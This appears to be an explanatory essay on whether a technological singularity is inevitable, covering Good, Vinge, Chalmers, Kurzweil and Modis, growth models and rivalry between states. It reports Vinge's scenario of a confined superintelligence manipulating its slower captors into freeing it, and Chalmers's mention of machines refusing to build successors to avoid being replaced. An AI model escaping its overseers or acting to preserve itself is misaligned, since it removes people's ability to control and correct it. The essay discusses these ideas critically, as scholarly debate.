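# Is a technological singularity inevitable, and would superintelligence reorder world power?

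## What the singularity is and what "inevitable" could mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that earlier ways of predicting and steering human affairs stop working. In most versions, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI). People build AI systems that help build better AI systems, which in turn help build the next, a cycle researchers call recursive self-improvement. If the cycle runs far enough, it produces superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks.

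For decades, the singularity was discussed mainly by mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a few futurists. In July 2026, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, both said it had already arrived. Other people who know the field well think it will never come, or that governments can still decide whether it does. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "singularity" means.

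### Three meanings of "singularity"

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change survives only secondhand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir written the year after von Neumann's death, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and the changes it made to how people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, and he did not date it or say which of them chose the word. The passage does not mention intelligent machines.

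Both men would have known the mathematical term "essential singularity". It means a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, so knowing roughly where you are tells you almost nothing about the function's value. Whether or not Ulam intended that meaning, it suits the oldest sense of the singularity, a point beyond which we cannot predict. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the term, used it in much this way, arguing that people cannot forecast what minds greater than their own will do.

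A different meaning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion". This is a runaway process in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of advances happen in months or less. Unlike the horizon, an intelligence explosion can be detected by measurement, at least in principle.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "singularity" in its mathematical sense. In this sense, it is only a feature of a model, in which the curve for AI capability has a vertical asymptote, meaning that it rises to infinity at a specific date.

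Each of these can occur without the others. An AI project that became a thousand times more capable in six months and then stalled would be a runaway with no asymptote. Engineered human brains could leave a society unable to foresee its own future without any runaway in machines. And an equation can go to infinity when the thing it describes does not. It is clearest to use "singularity" for the loss of prediction and control, "intelligence explosion" for the runaway, and "growth to infinity in finite time" when an equation implies it.

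The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" for existing AI, which complicates the term. President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 29 September 2026, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of the same day. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, gives the order's number as 14434. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites and reports. Trump's reason, in the text printed in the Hindustan Times's *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, is that current systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

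But the new name covers the same technologies as the old one. The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. An American official who says that the country has "Super Intelligence" is therefore not claiming that it has machines that outthink the best humans. Arnold & Porter note that the order changes no statute and puts no duties on private parties, although it started a 60-day process to draft a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. Trump later said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would make the term mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

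### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument about runaways turns on one short equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the capability or efficiency of AI, t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which A is growing at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, expresses how strongly present capability feeds back into further growth. (Ord writes the exponent as r, a letter that other authors use for a different quantity.)

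When p = 1, the speed of growth is proportional to A, so a system twice as capable improves twice as fast. But it must also improve twice as much to double again, so every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth, as with compound interest.

When p = 2, a system twice as capable improves four times as fast but has twice as far to go to its next doubling, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 years. The curve is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote at the end of the second year.

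| A, as a multiple of its starting value | Time taken if p = 1 | Time taken if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 8 | 3 years | 1.75 years |
| 16 | 4 years | 1.875 years |
| 1,024 | 10 years | 2 years less about 17 hours |

Any exponent above 1 eventually has the same effect. With p = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, A becomes infinite after roughly 15 years. With p below 1, A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. In this equation, a small difference in p that would be hard to detect in a few years of data can therefore determine whether percentage growth slows or A becomes infinite in a finite time.

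The claim is that a hyperbola might fit a long stretch of the growth in AI capability better than an exponential does, before some limit takes over. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. In the p = 2 example, the twentieth doubling would take one minute, and a practical limit, such as the time needed to run an experiment or build a chip, would surely slow the growth before then.

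Human population growth is an example of this. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which is the p = 2 pattern. A hyperbola described that history rather well. The growth rate began to fall in the 1960s, so the population never became infinite, but by then it had grown from a few million to billions. A model that described only the equivalent stage of an AI boom would still describe the part that matters.

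Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. The equation, which economists like because it is simple, leaves this case out. If A grows at a rate proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm, the doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. That series has an infinite sum, so A eventually outgrows every exponential but never reaches an asymptote. Showing that AI progress is accelerating in percentage terms would therefore not show that it is heading for a mathematical singularity.

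An exponential curve has no special moment. When Altman said that the singularity had come, he also described it as one continuous exponential without a single decisive tipping point, which means it has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

The shape of the curve also matters for rivalry. Suppose a competitor follows the leader's path exactly six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. On the p = 2 curve from the table, the leader is twice as capable after 18 months and seven times as capable after 23, though the competitor is still only six months behind. This is why Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. However, seven times the capability may not give the leader seven times the power, or any usable power.

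### Three claims in one question

To ask whether the singularity is inevitable, and whether superintelligence would reorder world power, is to ask about three claims at once:

- A runaway in machine intelligence can happen.
- Nobody can prevent it.
- It would overturn the balance of power among states.

People tend to accept or reject these claims together, but they don't have to. A runaway might be possible but preventable. Ord takes the possibility seriously enough to work out its mathematics, and in the same paper lists ways to restrain it: limits on how much capability may rise in a month, compulsory pauses at set levels, and bans on some methods. A runaway might also leave the balance of power unchanged if several countries went through it together.

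The claim that nobody can prevent a singularity strictly assumes that one is possible. Its defenders, however, usually argue that nobody can stop the race towards runaway AI progress, which could be true even if such progress is impossible. Companies and governments might press on whatever anyone decided, but find that each improvement in AI took more research than the last. Progress would then slow, and every country would end up with much the same tools.

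The claim that superintelligence would reorder world power is conditional, so it can be true even if superintelligence never arrives. A full-scale nuclear war would overturn the world order, but people can prevent one and so far have. A runaway in AI could also be both disruptive and preventable. Even if a runaway is impossible, AI could still reorder the world more slowly, as steam power did in the nineteenth century, when decades of fairly ordinary industrial growth gave Britain a lead over its rivals.

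The claims a government accepts make a large difference to what it should do. If it believes all three, it has a reason to try to build superintelligence first. If it believes a runaway is possible and would shift power, but that people can prevent one, it has a reason to seek a treaty. If it expects AI to shift power without a runaway, it should probably worry less about the frontier of research and more about how quickly its factories, laboratories and armed forces put AI to use.

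### What "inevitable" could mean

"Inevitable" is just as ambiguous. In its strongest sense, it means that a law or trend fixes the outcome, as the motions of the Earth and Moon fix the date of an eclipse. The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes closest to this sense with his law of accelerating returns, in which he treats the exponential progress of technology as a regularity of history. Unlike an eclipse, a trend in computing depends on many decisions to spend money and hire people, and it holds only as long as people keep making them. Defending inevitability in this sense requires showing that the trend would continue even if those decisions changed.

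In a weaker sense, "inevitable" means that competition forces the outcome, though no law of nature does. Suppose two states could each build superintelligence. Each would most like to build it alone. Its second choice is that both hold back, its third is that both build, and its last is that only the rival builds. Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so two rational states would both build, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

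The result depends on that ranking. If leaders came to think that a superintelligence would escape its builder's control, they might rank mutual restraint above building alone, and their best response to a rival's restraint would be to hold back too. Each would still need a way to check that the other was holding back. Inspections and penalties can also change the ranking by making it riskier to build in secret. So an argument from competition needs evidence from outside the game about what the rivals want and what they can see of each other.

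Ulam recalled that von Neumann, one of the creators of game theory, was right in most of his guesses about events leading up to and during the Second World War. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come. Ulam suspected that he took too exclusively rational a view of what causes historical events, possibly because of an "over-formalized game theory approach". One man's error proves little, but it is the kind of error to watch for.

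In the weakest sense, "inevitable" means that the outcome is likely unless people act together to prevent it. This is a conditional forecast, and calling it inevitability stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. People might warn that a river will probably flood a town without a levee so that the town will build one. Someone who holds this view about AI may sound as alarmed as a fatalist but, unlike the fatalist, think treaties and laws are worth the effort.

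Any of these claims also needs a date. Events can refute the claim that a singularity will happen by 2035, but no delay, even a pause of fifty years, can refute the claim that it will happen eventually. The undated claim is nearly useless to anyone who has to decide what to do now, because it holds whether the runaway comes soon or a generation later, a difference that would matter to most people alive today.

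### World order

A world order is the distribution of power among states, together with the rules and institutions that rest on it. Scholars of international relations usually describe it by counting the leading powers. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Europe was multipolar, with several leading powers (Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and, before long, France again) that managed many of their disputes through congresses. From the late 1940s until 1991 the world was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union each leading an alliance. It became unipolar when the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States as the one leading power.

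"Reordering" world power can mean a modest change or a drastic one. The leading state may change while the system goes on much as before, as happened when the United States took over Britain's place in finance and at sea. The number of leading powers may also change, and the system's rules with it. The most drastic change would be for superintelligence to give one state what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals if it chose to. The end of the Cold War did not give the United States such a lead, even at its peak in the 1990s, because Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads.

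Forecasts about world order are in some tension with the idea that the singularity is a horizon beyond which nobody can foresee human affairs. If that idea is right, nobody can say which state will lead after the singularity, or whether states will still hold power. The forecasts make most sense for the period leading up to it, while governments still command armies and chip supplies and can still tell who is ahead.

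## Good, Vinge and Chalmers: the argument that it will happen if it can

The case that a singularity is inevitable combines two arguments. The first is that a machine more intelligent than its builders would set off runaway growth in machine intelligence. The second is that if anyone can build such a machine, competition will make sure that somebody does. The statistician I. J. Good made the first argument in the 1960s, and the novelist Vernor Vinge added the second in the 1990s. People often repeat them together, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

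### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. His argument takes only a few lines. With the steps that he left to the reader, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
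2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same goes for that machine, and for each one after it.
6. If every machine does what it can, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

Good wrote down the first three steps of the argument and then skipped to the conclusion, an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing steps in *The Singularity*.

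Good added a mechanism to the existing idea that machines would overtake us. Alan Turing, who had worked with Good on breaking German codes during the Second World War, predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Luke Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

The mechanism starts only once the first ultraintelligent machine exists, and Good gave much looser reasons for thinking that anyone could build one. Good (1962) suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce a machine with a baby's intelligence, and a little more would produce one with that of a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. B. V. Bowden objected that there was no point in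 building a machine as clever as a person when there are easier ways to make people. Good replied in the 1965 paper that a machine costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He was guessing at these costs before anyone had built a machine with the intelligence of a lizard.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat points out that people tend to leave out two parts of Good's paper when they quote it. Good opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also said the machine would be the last invention we need ever make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So Good was urging people to build the machine, which is different from claiming that nobody could stop them.

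Good seems to have reached that second view later. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. A course page at Roanoke College quotes Barrat's account, in which Good came to think that international competition made it impossible to prevent machines from taking over.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge had made the same argument from competition the centre of his case. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He did not think that this intelligence had to come from AI alone. He listed four routes:

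- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
- People and computers become so closely connected that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

The existence of several routes made Vinge more confident, presumably because a ban on one would leave the others open. He thought networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, would very likely be an easier route than pure AI, since human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems. He was less sure they would be safer. In *Technological Singularity*, another version of the same essay, he warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite" that still had our evolved taste for deadly competition.

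He based his date mostly on hardware. Computers had improved at a steady pace for decades, and he thought it foolish to expect a human-level mind until they matched the power of a human brain. Even then, the software would probably take longer. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. But the steady trend could give a date only if they knew how much computing power the brain had, and they disagreed about that. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

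Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been promising for three decades that AI was thirty years away. To avoid doing the same, he gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

He also distinguished "weakly superhuman" minds, which are like ours but much faster, from "strongly superhuman" minds, which are better in some way that speed alone cannot supply. Vinge's example was a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching a single human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence pictured the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow a singularity.

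But Vinge argued that even the weak kind would escape from confinement. He compared it to a person locked in a house, with only a limited data connection to captors who think a million times more slowly. For each day the captors experience, the prisoner has more than 2,700 years to plan. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually give them "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free.

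This analogy assumes a captive that wants to leave, as a person would, but whether a machine would want to leave depends on how people build it. Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, so competing developers would favour the more dangerous version.

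### The premise about rivals

The same argument carries his claim that nobody can prevent a singularity. If it can happen, Vinge wrote, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". His reasoning has three steps:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. The advantage is so compelling that some competitor will always pursue it.
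3. So a law or custom that forbids the advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.

These claims about what rivals want and how they behave give no reason to think that anyone can build a superhuman mind. A perpetual-motion machine would give a country free energy for its factories and armies, and no ban could remove the temptation to build one. Nobody has one, because the laws of physics rule it out. Vinge concedes this point with his "if", but people drop that condition when they shorten his claim to "it will happen".

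Vinge's argument about rivals also has a gap. He says that each advance in automation gives a competitive advantage, and he is surely right about most advances, such as a better chip or a better program for moving supplies. But he also says that a superhuman machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. If so, the country that builds one can't count on keeping any advantage from it. A government that believed the whole essay would therefore have less reason to race than one that believed only the part about competitive advantage.

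Vinge could answer that nobody may know which step is the last. He expected the event to surprise even the researchers involved, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. I think this is his best defence, but it makes the outcome depend on ignorance as well as rivalry, and people can sometimes learn what they don't know by measuring it.

He offers little evidence about how rivals behave. The only laws against thinking machines that he mentions are fictional, and he describes them with a phrase from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He does not examine any real case in which competitors gave up a useful technology. The premise may still be right, but as he states it, it is an assumption about politics that historical evidence could support or weaken.

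Vinge thought people could influence what kind of singularity they get, but could not choose to avoid one. He wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that we have the freedom to set the initial conditions.

### Signs that the singularity was not coming

Vinge twice described what the world would look like if he was wrong. In the 1993 essay, he imagined that single brain cells might do far more computing than most researchers believed, or that the philosophers who doubted machine thought might be right. In that case, he expected hardware improvements to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. He thought we would have some very powerful machines, but that none would ever "wake up".

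Fourteen years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) described a scenario, the "Age of Failed Dreams", in which software failures prevent the singularity. Human engineers would still create the software, and ever larger projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could disguise it. Because nobody could use faster chips, demand for them would fall. Manufacturers would slow down, and hardware progress would stall without reaching any physical barrier. By 2040, the singularity would still not have happened.

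Vinge still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome for the near future, short of a catastrophe. But he described three futures without one: a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, a long golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the last much more plausible than the golden age.

As of October 2026, the signs of failure Vinge described are mostly missing. The speed of individual processors did stop rising quickly in the mid-2000s, but designers found other ways to add computing power. Demand for advanced chips has soared, and AI systems now write software. This is evidence against the kind of failure he described, but much weaker evidence that a singularity is coming, since ordinary progress in useful software could explain all of these developments.

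Vinge's window has a little over four years left. Altman and Musk claim that the singularity has already arrived, which would put it inside the window, but Vinge used a stricter standard. In the 2007 talk, he defined the singularity by the arrival of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

Even a missed deadline might not settle the matter, because Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, allowed for a "soft takeoff", in which the transition to superintelligence takes years and people can dispute when it began and ended.

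Other forecasts that gave a date have already failed. Chalmers notes that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, predicted in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021. Yudkowsky later dropped the date and the hardware-based argument behind it. Good also guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems do use artificial neural networks.

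Every sign on Vinge's two lists is an engineering failure, the threats he adds in 2007 are catastrophes, and none of them is a ban that holds. We can therefore use the lists to test whether people can build a superhuman machine, but not whether rivals would refrain from building one. Evidence against his premise about rivals would be, for example, two leading powers that could both build a more capable system and were both seen to leave it unbuilt for a decade.

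### From AI to AI++

Chalmers set out to make Good's argument precise enough that an opponent would have to say which step was wrong. He used three labels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step of his argument holds only "absent defeaters", which means roughly that nothing gets in the way:

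1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So the world will have AI++ within a few centuries.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Vinge expected faster progress and would have been surprised if superhuman intelligence came after 2030.

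When Chalmers presented an early version in a talk, the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he would not define his terms and that "absent defeaters" meant only that nothing would get in the way. That reading would make the argument empty. In the paper, he defined the terms and limited a defeater to something that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they already have. If nobody has the ability to build a better machine, then one of the premises is false, and the missing ability does not count as a defeater.

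He offers two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to do it faster. He measures intelligence by what a system does, so he does not claim that the result would be conscious. His opponents can say that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. He also concedes that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, which he blames more on software than on hardware.

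The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. They need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He points out that sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has the same problem, since a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. People now build AI this way, so the premise is easier to believe than it was in 2010, although nobody can be sure the method will keep working beyond the human level.

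The third premise is Good's argument again, and Chalmers found that it depends on an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis. This thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good reasoned that each machine would have a better successor, but he did not say how much better.

If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as at the start. If instead the first gain is 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, the machines improve forever but never get more than about 21% above their starting point.

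Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible over the range that matters. His evidence is that small differences between human minds can make a large difference to what they design. For example, Turing could design a computer when an average person could not. This is suggestive, but Turing worked within a community of mathematicians and engineers, and one invention doesn't establish how much design ability grows with intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad has since attacked this part of the argument, partly by arguing that good ideas get harder to find.

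Greater speed might make up for some of the loss. Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. If the designers are machines running on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and speed becomes infinite after four years, as on the p = 2 curve. Physical limits rule out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, but his argument needs only a large increase.

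### Why a choice not to build matters most

Chalmers also restated the argument without "intelligence", for readers who doubt that there is any such single thing. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link from that ability to others that we care about. It also needs somebody to use the ability. Each of these can fail:

| Kind of obstacle | What would happen |
|---|---|
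| Structural: a ceiling | Humans turn out to be near the highest intelligence possible |
| Structural: no takeoff | Higher intelligence is possible, but we cannot create it |
| Structural: diminishing returns | Each generation improves less than the one before |
| Correlation | Machines become far better programmers without becoming much better at science, war or politics |
| Situational defeater | A disaster or a shortage of resources stops the work |
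| Motivational defeater | People, or the machines themselves, decide not to create the next generation |

Among the structural obstacles, Chalmers took diminishing returns most seriously, but he thought it would be odd if evolution had happened to reach the ceiling on intelligence. In a reply to his paper, Prinz (2013) said the most serious problem for the argument was a situational defeater, namely that human life may end long before anyone creates a singularity. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. Governments might prevent the work by legal, financial or military means. Machines might also decline to build their successors, because people designed them that way or because they saw no benefit in being replaced. Good had already considered a machine that refuses to design a better one.

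Motivational defeaters also matter most to the question of inevitability. A structural obstacle would prevent a runaway whatever anybody wanted, and a disaster that ended the research would prevent one without anybody choosing that outcome. If neither occurs, people are able to start a runaway, and whether one happens depends on whether someone chooses to. Chalmers's qualification "absent defeaters" sets this question aside, so his conclusion can be entirely correct even if people are able to refuse a singularity.

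His conclusion leads to inevitability only if you add Vinge's premise that any refusal will eventually fail. Chalmers heard a version of that premise at West Point, the US Army's academy, when he and a group of cadets and staff discussed whether the American government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

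Some officers reasoned this way around 2010, and their reasoning is reasonable enough if the United States would be stopping alone. They might not have said the same about a ban that also bound their rivals and that American inspectors could check.

Chalmers doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. It would have to hold everywhere, year after year, and a single AI+ that greatly values creating something more intelligent than itself might be enough to start a runaway. But he adds that such a machine would make a singularity inevitable only if it came first. If other AI+ systems already existed, they might be able to control it and block the path to AI++. The order in which people build these machines, and the goals they give them, could therefore still decide the outcome.

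## Kurzweil's argument from accelerating technology

Vinge's case for inevitability depends on rivals being unable to hold back, but Ray Kurzweil reached the same conclusion by extrapolating a technological trend. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, he enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1965, the year Gordon Moore published his prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil later argued that Moore had noticed part of a much longer trend. If he is right, ordinary research will bring about a singularity more or less on schedule, even without an arms race.

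### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out the trend as a general law of evolution, first biological and then technological. For technology, it works like this:

1. Any single technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then very quickly, and then levels off as engineers exhaust what the approach can do.
2. As it levels off, researchers come under pressure to find a replacement.
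3. The replacement begins an S-curve of its own and carries progress further.
4. Joined together, the S-curves form one continuing exponential.
5. Each advance helps to produce the next, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases.

Suppose three technologies, one after another, each make computing 1,000 times cheaper over twenty years and then stall. Someone who studies only the second will see growth that ends, even though the three together make computing a billion times cheaper over sixty years, so that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two years.

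In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) supported his argument by plotting 49 famous computing devices from the previous century. The devices used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last, and Kurzweil expected three-dimensional chips to follow. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he said that innovation turns the separate S-curves into an exponential curve.

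His preferred measure is how much computation a dollar buys. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), he said that the power of information technology was doubling every year and would grow by a factor of a billion in 25 years. But 25 yearly doublings give a factor of only about 34 million. Reaching a billion in that time requires a doubling every ten months on average, so the forecast already relies on the fifth step.

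### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict when computers would match it. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) said that four methods gave estimates of between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second for reproducing the function of every brain region. He used the highest figure, which would give ten billion people a combined total of about 10^26 calculations per second.

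In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined. If the world spent $1 trillion a year at that price, each year's purchases would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. He therefore chose 2045 as the date of the singularity.

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly said that AI will match people at every task by 2029. He also says that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

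Kurzweil's singularity is much gentler than Vinge's. Vinge thought the old rules might vanish "in the blink of an eye", and cited a story in which the major changes take hours. Kurzweil puts sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. He also expects humans to merge with AI, so the superintelligent beings in control at the end would partly be ourselves, or at least those of us who joined, rather than the strangers who overtake us in Vinge's version.

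Vinge and Kurzweil also mean different things by "inevitable". Vinge's argument would lose its main premise if every capable country signed a ban and kept it. Kurzweil's argument doesn't depend on rivalry, but he still has to explain why the trend would survive such a ban. His best attempt is an analogy, which the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces. A gas as a whole obeys precise laws even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He says overall progress is similarly predictable, even though individual projects are not.

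The analogy with molecules explains why one company's failure doesn't noticeably change the curve, but it is much less useful for predicting the effect of a ban. Unlike molecules, researchers can all lose their funding in the same recession or obey the same law or treaty. Kurzweil's data also come from a century in which nearly everyone with influence wanted cheaper computers, so we can't use them to predict what would happen to the curve if powerful governments wanted to stop it.

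### An exponential has no special point

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, objected that an exponential curve looks the same at every point. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in The Technium that he reposted twenty years after writing it, he calls the singularity a continuing illusion, always about to happen and never arriving.

Kurzweil accepted the mathematics but replied that he had never meant a point of infinity. His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see. He added that smooth growth can still have sudden effects. When Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The later growth from 10 million to 80 million had the same shape but changed many more people's lives.

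This is a fair answer, but it makes the 2045 date depend on a judgment about how much computation it would take to transform society. If a thousandth of Kurzweil's amount were enough, and computation per dollar doubled every year, the date would be about ten years earlier.

The physicist Theodore Modis made a similar complaint about the "knee", the point where Kurzweil says an exponential turns explosive. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) plots one exponential on four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moves from time 70 to time 7 as the scale changes.

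Some arguments that Kurzweil's curves lead to absurdity fail. He has said that the whole twentieth century achieved about as much as twenty years would at the pace of the year 2000, and that the next such batch of progress would take fourteen years and the one after it seven. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continues the halving and finds that it soon becomes absurd. The series 14 + 7 + 3.5 + ... adds up to 28 years, which would put infinite progress in 2028. But Kurzweil's underlying claim is that the pace doubles about every decade, which means successive batches take roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. Because this growth is exponential, progress keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite on any date.

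Kurzweil's chart of milestones is harder to defend. It runs from the origin of life to the computer and plots the wait until the next milestone against time before the present, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line. If each wait is a fixed fraction of the time remaining before the present, infinitely many milestones must fall just before the present, whenever the present is. A historian in 1900 who remembered recent events better than distant ones could have drawn much the same chart with its singularity in 1900. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and said the chart showed only that change had sped up.

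Kurzweil's argument depends on who picked the milestones, and Modis supplied them. Modis says the data came from fourteen lists he had compiled, two of which were not independent. He had added the missing dates to one, and the other was his own guesswork. A third list came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil then added the average of thirteen of the lists and, according to Modis, counted it as a fifteenth independent source.

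### Where the S-curve ends

Modis thinks the whole cascade will level off too. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic equation, which describes many kinds of growth in a limited space:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

Here X is the amount of growth so far, M is the ceiling and a sets the pace. While X is far below M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. When X is 1% of M, the matching exponential is only 1% too high. By 13% of M, it is 15% too high, and the difference is visible in decent data.

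So a good exponential fit can't show whether the ceiling is near or far. Modis tried to estimate the ceiling from the trend's knee, the point where growth begins to look explosive. He judged that world population, American oil production and Moore's law each reached this point at between 7% and 13% of their ceilings, and concluded that any trend at its knee can grow at most another fourteenfold. In 2006, using a looser version of the method, he put the ultimate limit of computer power below 10^25 operations per second, while Kurzweil expected 10^50 or more.

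But this measures something objective from a point that Modis himself calls subjective. If someone had placed the knee of computing in the 1980s, when personal computers reached ordinary offices, a doubling every two years would have used up the fourteenfold growth in under eight years.

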